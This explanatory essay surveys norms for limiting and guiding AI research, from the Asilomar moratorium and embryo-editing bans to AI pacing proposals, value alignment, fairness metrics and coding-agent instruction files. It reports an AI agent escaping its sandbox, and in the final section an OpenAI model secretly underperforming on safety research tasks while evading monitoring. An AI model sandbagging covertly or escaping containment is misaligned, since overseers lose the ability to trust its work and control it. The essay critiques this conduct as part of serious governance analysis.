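Biologists had more success at Asilomar, four decades before the AI conference. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them. The group feared that a new organism might escape and spread disease.

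About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed stricter containment, which could include sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

The moratorium held partly because it was easy to obey. It lasted seven months and covered a few experiments that any specialist could recognise. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, followed it with guidelines based on the scale and made compliance a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He treated them in Israel and Italy, but NIH still withdrew some of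 his grants. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years of issuing them, as evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, and this probably helped to keep researchers' support.

Public funders could put similar conditions on university AI research, but they have much less influence over the companies that build the most advanced models with their own money. NIH had the same problem with private biotechnology firms, which could choose whether to follow its guidelines, but in the 1970s those firms were small and new.

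Containment is also less dependable for software that can look for a way out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent at OpenAI escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and that the company responded in September by pausing training and testing of its strongest models.

Most AI research needs no special material that an authority could control. Someone with a laptop, public code and a downloaded model can do useful work in any country. Training the largest models is the exception, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and an enormous amount of electricity. Governments could use access to those chips much as NIH used grants. They would have to act before training ended, because a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy to another country and adapt with far less computing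 power than training required.

### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried no serious penalty. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics-review documents. A year later China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

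Most other countries that had addressed the question already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited this, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. By 2025 no other scientist had announced a birth from an edited embryo, although American start-ups had begun raising money for research on embryo editing.

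The ban covers an unusually clear-cut act, implanting an edited embryo. To do it, a doctor needs a fertility clinic, a patient and several colleagues who could lose their licences. Demand is also low, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. If the start-ups increase demand, the ban will be harder to uphold.

An AI company doesn't need a patient or a clinic, and it can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anyone. Many companies and governments also expect to gain from more capable AI. A prohibition would therefore work best against a narrow, recognisable product, such as a model trained specifically to design dangerous viruses. It would be much less effective against superintelligence, which developers might reach through hundreds of small improvements, none of which looks like the forbidden act.

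He Jiankui's case also shows that authorities may not detect prohibited research in time to stop it. They punished him after he announced what he had done, when the twins had already been born.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves to ethical standards

The European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using some AI systems, including most that infer the emotions of pupils or employees. These prohibitions don't cover research on such systems.

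Two exemptions in Article 2 protect research more generally. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university could therefore build an emotion detector for classrooms and test it on actors in a laboratory. If the researchers tested it in a real school, they would lose the second exemption and have to argue that the first applied.

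Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to the laboratory. For everything else, the Act's preamble says that researchers should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". It doesn't list these standards, and a preamble can't create a duty by itself. That leaves the university's ethics committee, if there is one that considers such questions, to decide whether anybody should build a classroom emotion detector.

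The exemptions are reasonable for that university, because a regulator who inspected every prototype would slow down a lot of harmless work. They are harder to defend for a company that trains a very powerful model and uses it only to develop the next one. The company could argue that this is purely research and development, so the Act doesn't apply. If it later sells a general-purpose model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, it must assess and reduce the risks, including those from development. But by then it may have been using the model internally for months.

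The EU's own advisers want more caution about the pace of AI. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers argued in a joint statement, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They would let lower-risk applications move faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission's news page called a joint statement from the two groups an unusual step.

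Reversibility is a useful test because it doesn't depend on predicting exactly what will go wrong. A city can switch off a bad system for timing traffic lights, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the advisers attach their strictest conditions to deployments. They also rely heavily on enforcing the AI Act, which leaves out most of what happens before release, and they don't say at what level of risk a laboratory should stop.

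### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two weeks later Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. But he also thinks developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

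Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had adopted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting the model to act as its developers intend) than it then met. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed.

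Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to let this happen without human intervention and understanding. He proposes a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The government could also stop a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

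The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The table gives the medians from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait | Developers keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
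| 60–90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The first estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's researchers keep working, so they will know more when they start the postponed run in January than they did in November. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates this delay, and calls the estimates for the 60–90-day wait highly uncertain.

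The main aim was to improve security and alignment, which the forecast doesn't measure. Two or three days is a poor result for holding back dangerous capabilities, but the six weeks could still be worthwhile if they prevent a theft of the weights. A better test would be whether outside evaluators find in January that Anthropic has met its new standard. If it has not, the company should wait longer.

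A more serious gap in the proposed law is that it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count. When Lifland's group estimated the law's effect, it generously assumed that every small improvement would trigger the wait. An agency could close the gap by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small gains would add up.

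### Agreeing on a limit

OpenAI proposed thresholds that several companies would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity and suggested that laboratories use it to compare models and set safety standards. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

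This is a threshold norm, but most of its details are still undecided. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves out the first limit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that breaks the rules. Pachocki comes closer to giving a number. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

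Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If Pachocki's figures use natural logarithms, the range he is worried about is around a perplexity of 2.

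This measure is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and a developer can measure prediction before anyone has thought of a test for those abilities.

Comparing companies' models by loss per token is hard because companies split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. If one company's software treats the word as a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the other company's software splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each, the average loss per token is 0.69, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by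 the number of characters instead of tokens, on a text that both companies use, would remove most of this difference.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

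Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

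Companies could also cheat, at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

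Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov and his co-authors doubt that the result transfers reliably, especially once a cap has made later training the only way to improve. Still, halving the speed would slow AI far more than delaying one training run by six weeks.

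Kaplan's objections are convincing against using loss as the only measure, and Pachocki had already suggested combining it with others. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear. But companies could manipulate them too, for example by withholding their best results or testing a weakened version, so someone outside the company needs to run the tests. Neither company has named an outside tester. Both also have a commercial interest in which measures are used, which is a good reason not to let them decide.

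### Freedom of inquiry and other objections

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. One reason for this freedom is that governments have often judged science badly. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics because it conflicted with the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with political backing, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. A government with the power to forbid dangerous AI research could also forbid research that embarrasses it.

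Freedom of inquiry protects asking questions and publishing answers more clearly than it protects building a system that other people have to live with. Medical researchers have accepted limits on their experiments since Nuremberg, and the Charter allows proportionate restrictions set out in law. Asking questions and building systems are harder to separate in AI, where researchers often have to train a model to find out what it can do. But they can answer many questions with small models, so a limit on only the largest training runs would not affect most research. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of political abuse by publishing their reasons and giving each restriction an expiry date.

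Dual use, meaning that the same work can help or harm, is an argument both for and against limits. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had taken a model built to avoid toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A ban on such models would also have stopped their use in the search for new medicines. In a related argument, Amodei says that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

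A norm can restrict the dangerous step without banning the whole field. The drug company could keep its model and restrict who may reverse the search. This is harder with general-purpose models, because the same training may produce both the dangerous ability and the useful one. A model's usefulness for defense is a reason to give defenders early access, but not necessarily to release it to everyone.

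Companies most often object that if a careful laboratory stops, a less careful one may take the lead and build the same technology. OpenAI uses this argument to support shared rules, so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind. According to StanislavKrym's extract, Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing a full six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead over China.

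That is an argument against a long pause by one company or country, but not against every delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. He also doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, since a company that stays in front to set a good example encourages others to race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

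Whether Lifland's plan is wise depends heavily on whether each country could check what the other was doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would help inspectors find major training runs. Improvements in training methods are much easier to hide, so an agreement that counted only chips would weaken as methods improved.

The remaining objection is that nobody can know what a forbidden line of research would have produced. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA research in 1974, for example, would have prevented scientists from using the technique to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978. American regulators approved that insulin for people with diabetes in 1982.

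Unforeseeable harm deserves the same weight as unforeseeable benefit, so uncertainty about what research will lead to isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead. It is, however, a reason to prefer temporary limits to permanent ones. The biologists' seven-month moratorium postponed some experiments, and researchers still developed insulin within the decade. But if the research would have led to a treatment, even a short delay means some patients will die before it arrives.

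## Building ethical norms into algorithms and trained models

Norms about research goals determine which systems developers may build. Those systems will make thousands of decisions that no committee reviews, so developers also have to build ethical norms into them. Algorithmic ethics is the study and design of algorithms whose decisions meet ethical requirements such as fairness. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act according to chosen human values or intentions.

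*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides value alignment into a technical problem (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative one (which values to encode). Gabriel doubts that developers can solve the technical problem now and load the values later, as some engineers hope, because the technique affects which values they can encode. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, suits utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Making such a system respect a right, which nobody may violate even to increase total happiness, is much harder.

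### Rules, examples and hybrids

Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality* (2005), distinguished three approaches to building ethics into a machine. In a top-down approach, designers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the software. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns from examples or from trial and error. A hybrid approach combines the two.

Explicit rules are easier to check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that programmers have long experience verifying rule-based software. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* adds that people can predict what a rule-based machine will do and examine how it reached a decision. If a hospital programs a robot never to give a drug without a nurse's confirmation, an engineer can test that rule before the robot reaches a ward.

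Top-down design typically fails because the rules conflict or don't cover the case. "Obey posted speed limits" is easy to program but doesn't cover a child running into the road. "Never cause harm to a human being" does, but a programmer can't turn it into code without deciding what counts as harm and how likely it must be. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), the source of both examples, adds that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that a computer cannot work through all the consequences of an act because they are endless. A designer can make some rules absolute and let others give way, but the machine will still behave acceptably only in the kinds of situation the designer predicted.

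Bottom-up designers don't have to state an ethical theory, but they need many good examples, and the system may still learn the wrong lesson from them. If every dishonest act in the training data involves money, for instance, the system may learn to avoid talking about money. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, also warns that a learning system may fail on cases unlike its training data. Allen and colleagues note that moral education is unreliable even for children.

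Gabriel's objection to bottom-up learning is more basic. A system cannot become ethical merely by imitating people, because what they do may be wrong. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

Value alignment in large language models is mostly bottom-up. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) classify learning from human feedback as bottom-up because it doesn't involve stating moral principles directly. They argue for hybrids of top-down and bottom-up methods, which they expect to be adaptable but still controllable and interpretable.

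### A hybrid that allocates kidneys

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. If several sets tie, the algorithm has to pick one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) broke these ties with values learned from members of the public.

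The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients a kidney allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health habits such as drinking, and general health. They then invented eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each should get the kidney.

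The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores:

P(i > j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the scores of patients i and j, and P(i > j) is the probability that a randomly chosen participant prefers i. Freedman and her co-authors illustrate this with three patients and 100 judgments on each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. With these scores, the probability that a beats b is 1.00 / 1.57, or about 64%, close to the observed 63%.

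In the real survey, the young, healthy light drinker scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission scored 0.003. A score measures how reliably people prefer one patient to another, so scores of 1 and 0.24 don't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

The researchers' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and only then uses the scores to choose among sets of that size. It never sacrifices two low-scoring patients for one high-scoring patient, because nobody in the survey had judged that trade-off.

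In five-year simulations, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of patients, but the adapted one matched patients with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest-scoring one. Almost all of the effect was on patient-donor pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results barely changed, so the ranking mattered much more than the exact scores.

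Either part of a hybrid can fail. The survey participants were not doctors and had no information about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers had also mentioned age as an example of a relevant fact, which probably made it a more popular answer. They left race out of the patient descriptions so that the algorithm could not use it directly, but a permitted fact such as general health may still be linked to race. Freedman and her co-authors present the system as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

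### Which values, when people disagree

Even with one user, "human values" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. The table applies them to the case of a man who has promised his family to stop gambling but asks an AI assistant to place a bet.

| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Place the bet exactly as he typed it, even with an extra zero |
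| Expressed intentions | Place the bet he meant |
| Revealed preferences | Suggest more bets, because he usually accepts them |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he were rational and knew the odds |
| Interests | Decline, and offer to help him block the betting site |
| Values | Follow moral principles that he or his society accepts, which would also take his family's savings into account |

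A developer who infers what people want only from their past behaviour will build a system that exploits addiction. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have always had little may ask for little. Following a person's interests avoids these problems, but stealing may be in that person's interest. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with principles, which can leave people free to direct the system within moral limits.

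This raises the question of who chooses the principles. Gabriel argues that even if a developer found the true moral theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who did not accept it. He instead looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

One approach is to use principles that people already share, though for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. People widely agree that nobody should be tortured, but they agree much less on whether an AI system must help provide everyone with health care. A system that only avoided violating rights would still need guidance on most of what it does.

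Another way to choose principles for AI is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety and some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. This is a good test for selfish principles, but whoever writes down what the imaginary people would agree to knows their own place in society.

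The remaining option is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method. But majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose three people rank privacy, safety and openness:

- Ana puts privacy first, then safety, then openness.
- Ben puts safety first, then openness, then privacy.
- Chloe puts openness first, then privacy, then safety.

Suppose three people each rank privacy, safety and openness. Two prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to openness, and two prefer openness to privacy. Whichever principle the developer puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. Economists have proved that every method of combining rankings breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable.

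Public involvement can still be useful, since legislatures face the same problem and still pass laws. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes projects that collect principles from representative samples of society or from the communities most affected. The choice of group can change the result. A representative sample of 1,000 people might include only a handful of wheelchair users, who would have the most to say about a delivery robot that blocks the pavement.

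### When two measures of fairness conflict

Developers who agree on a value still have to decide how to measure it. Suppose a court uses a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again if released before trial. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants. In each group, the classifier flags 80% of the defendants who would be arrested again, and 80% of the defendants it flags would be arrested again.

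| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| People who are not true cases | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The classifier treats the groups identically by two measures. But among defendants who would not have been arrested again, those in group A are four times as likely to stay in jail by mistake as those in group B.

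The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who are not true cases that the classifier flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who are true cases.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

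The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, the classifier correctly flags p × TPR × N. For each correct flag, it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags, or 0.25 here. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1−p) × N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

If two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both, its false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a classifier that never flags anyone by mistake and one that finds no true cases. A more accurate classifier would narrow the gap but wouldn't close it unless it eliminated false positives.

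The court could equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. It could flag more people in group B until the rate there also reached 20%, which would mean 16 false positives. If the classifier still found 16 true cases, half of its flags in group B would be wrong. Or the court could cut the rate in group A to 5%. If 80% of flags there still had to be correct, the classifier could find only 10 of the 50 true cases.

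Choosing among these measures is an ethical decision because they protect different people. An equal positive predictive value (PPV) helps the judge, because a flag then means the same thing in either group. An equal false positive rate protects defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, and an equal true positive rate matters most to possible victims. It is mathematically impossible for the court to satisfy all three, and deciding whose claim is strongest is not a mathematical question.

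In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had wrongly marked black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate predictions for both groups. The two sides were largely using different measures, so both sets of figures could be correct.

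*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that a utilitarian outlook dominates work on AI fairness, and proposes a shift towards deontology, which judges acts by duties instead of results. A utilitarian might accept unequal error rates if they led to the least harm overall. A deontologist could object, even if the ratio of errors improved, that a court is jailing a person because of how other people in his group behaved.

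The base rate also needs checking, because it counts new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the difference between 50 and 20 comes from the patrols. A classifier that passes every test against arrest records would then repeat the bias in them.

An engineer who picks the default fairness measure in a software package has decided, perhaps without noticing, who bears the model's extra mistakes. The developer should at least record the measure and who bears those mistakes, and a review committee with "fairness" among its criteria should ask for that record.

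### From a written norm to a trained model

Developers influence a language model's behaviour through training and through instructions it receives in use. The model has no single line of code where a programmer could insert a norm.

The best-established training method is preference learning. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one, usually with the help of written guidelines. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula applies here too, with p equal to e raised to the power of r:

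P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer A. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

The norm therefore reaches the model indirectly, through the guidelines and then the raters. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites studies showing that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A rater who imagines a worried parent will prefer the full answer, while one who imagines a suicidal teenager will prefer a cautious one. Guidelines that call for helpful and harmless answers allow either choice, so the model learns from the raters' own judgement.

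Pooling the raters' choices into a single score loses more information. If 64 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer, the score is the same whether everyone was slightly unsure or two groups firmly disagreed. A model trained to maximise the score will tend to give the blunt answer to everyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that this favours the majority of raters, who may not resemble the majority of users. Catapang adds that developers who rely on this stage without correcting biased training data may produce a model that only appears safe.

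Developers can use written norms more directly by training the model on a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle from the document and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model, instead of human raters, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. This is a kind of hybrid, since people write the principles and the model learns to apply them from examples. Outsiders can read and criticise the document more easily than a million individual choices by raters. But a vague principle is no clearer when a model interprets it instead of a person.

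Like any bottom-up system, a model trained on a constitution can learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Freedman and colleagues add that a system that nobody can interpret cannot give people understandable reasons for a controversial decision, which makes it hard to check whether it is working properly. High scores on the kinds of cases used in training don't prove that a model works properly, because it may fail on other kinds.

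Auditors therefore need to test a model in situations its developer didn't train for. Razeghi explains that a fixed collection of sample answers is not enough, because the model may answer differently in actual use, and a failure may appear only then.

They also need a standard for judging the answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three: public opinion, which has supported slavery; ethics experts, who disagree with each other; and the law, which permits most lies. Allen and his co-authors discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and tries to tell them apart. They note that this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly. These difficulties matter less for everyday requests, since most people agree that an assistant should not invent a patient's test results.

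### Instructions for coding agents

Anyone who uses a model can also give it norms in plain language, without retraining it. This takes little effort, and they can correct a bad instruction in a minute. Software projects are a good place to study this because many of them publish their instructions. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and changes software with some independence, and developers often keep a file of instructions for it alongside the project's code.

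Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 projects and published six examples. In one, the developers told the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". The researchers point out that this instruction has no trigger or means of enforcement, and that it is unclear what the agent should do differently. Another project's file lists names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and directs the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications get different results under different names, which is concrete enough for a programmer to run immediately.

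Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, followed this with a study of 40,079 files from 8,893 public projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples of the results by hand. About 39% of the files and 62% of the projects had at least one matching statement. They then read 702 samples closely to see what the developers wanted.

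| Principle | Share of files | Typical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Stop and ask a person before acting |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes; admit what failed or went untested |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid irreversible steps; run the tests |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Translate the text; support screen readers |
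| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people reject or undo the agent's work |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Preserve the author's own style and choices |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Don't overload the project's volunteers |

The 39% probably overstates developers' interest in ethics. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, so a rule about passwords counts even if the developer was thinking only of security.

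Developers wrote mostly about people close to the project, mentioning developers, maintainers or the project's community in 57% of the samples and end users or society in only 20%. Samples about fairness were the exception. 63% of them mentioned end users, but the developers treated fairness only as a matter of translation and accessibility. Both are worthwhile, but none of the 93 fairness files that the researchers read dealt with discrimination or bias.

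The list of names in the smaller study shows that such a rule is easy to write. Part of the reason for the omission may be that much software, such as a file compression program, makes no decisions about people and so can't discriminate against them. A sample limited to hiring, credit and benefits software would be a fairer test, and the same omission there would be much more serious.

The instructions on accountability have a similar gap. Of 95 files, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 required a person to review what it had produced. Approving a plan takes a few seconds and doesn't reveal a mistake in the resulting code. Some developers also worked against transparency. Of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, six included instructions from developers to remove the credit.

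Almost all of the instructions are ordinary prose with nothing to enforce them. The agent reads them along with everything else in its task, including text from strangers that may contradict them. Developers can also use permission settings, which block an action, or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at a set point. For example, a hook can scan every change for passwords before the agent saves it to the project's history. Settings, hooks and other technical files made up 1.4% of the files with ethical content. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a script can block a harmful command without containing wording that the researchers' method would detect.

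Hooks can't enforce every rule, because a script can detect a password but can't decide whether an explanation is honest. Developers could use hooks for rules with a clear test, such as comparing names, and keep prose instructions and human review for the rest. Nobody yet knows how well agents follow prose instructions. Treude and colleagues propose comparing agents' behaviour with and without the files, which would be a straightforward experiment.

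### When an AI agent does the research

Most norms in this field are based on the assumption that researchers are people, which is becoming less accurate. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, limits how soon a new model may help with research on its successors. An AI agent that does research also has to make some of the small decisions that research ethics leaves to a scientist's conscience, such as whether to report a failed test.

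*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse on some safety research than on comparable work with a different purpose, and did not disclose it. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks were questionable, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

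Many codes of conduct protect a human researcher's right to refuse to work on a project they object to. Staying on the project and secretly doing the work badly is misconduct, because colleagues will rely on the results. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. A developer can train a model to refuse openly and give its reasons, so that a supervisor can change the task or reassign it. If the model instead hides poor work, the supervisor may conclude that a safety method has failed when nobody has properly tried it.

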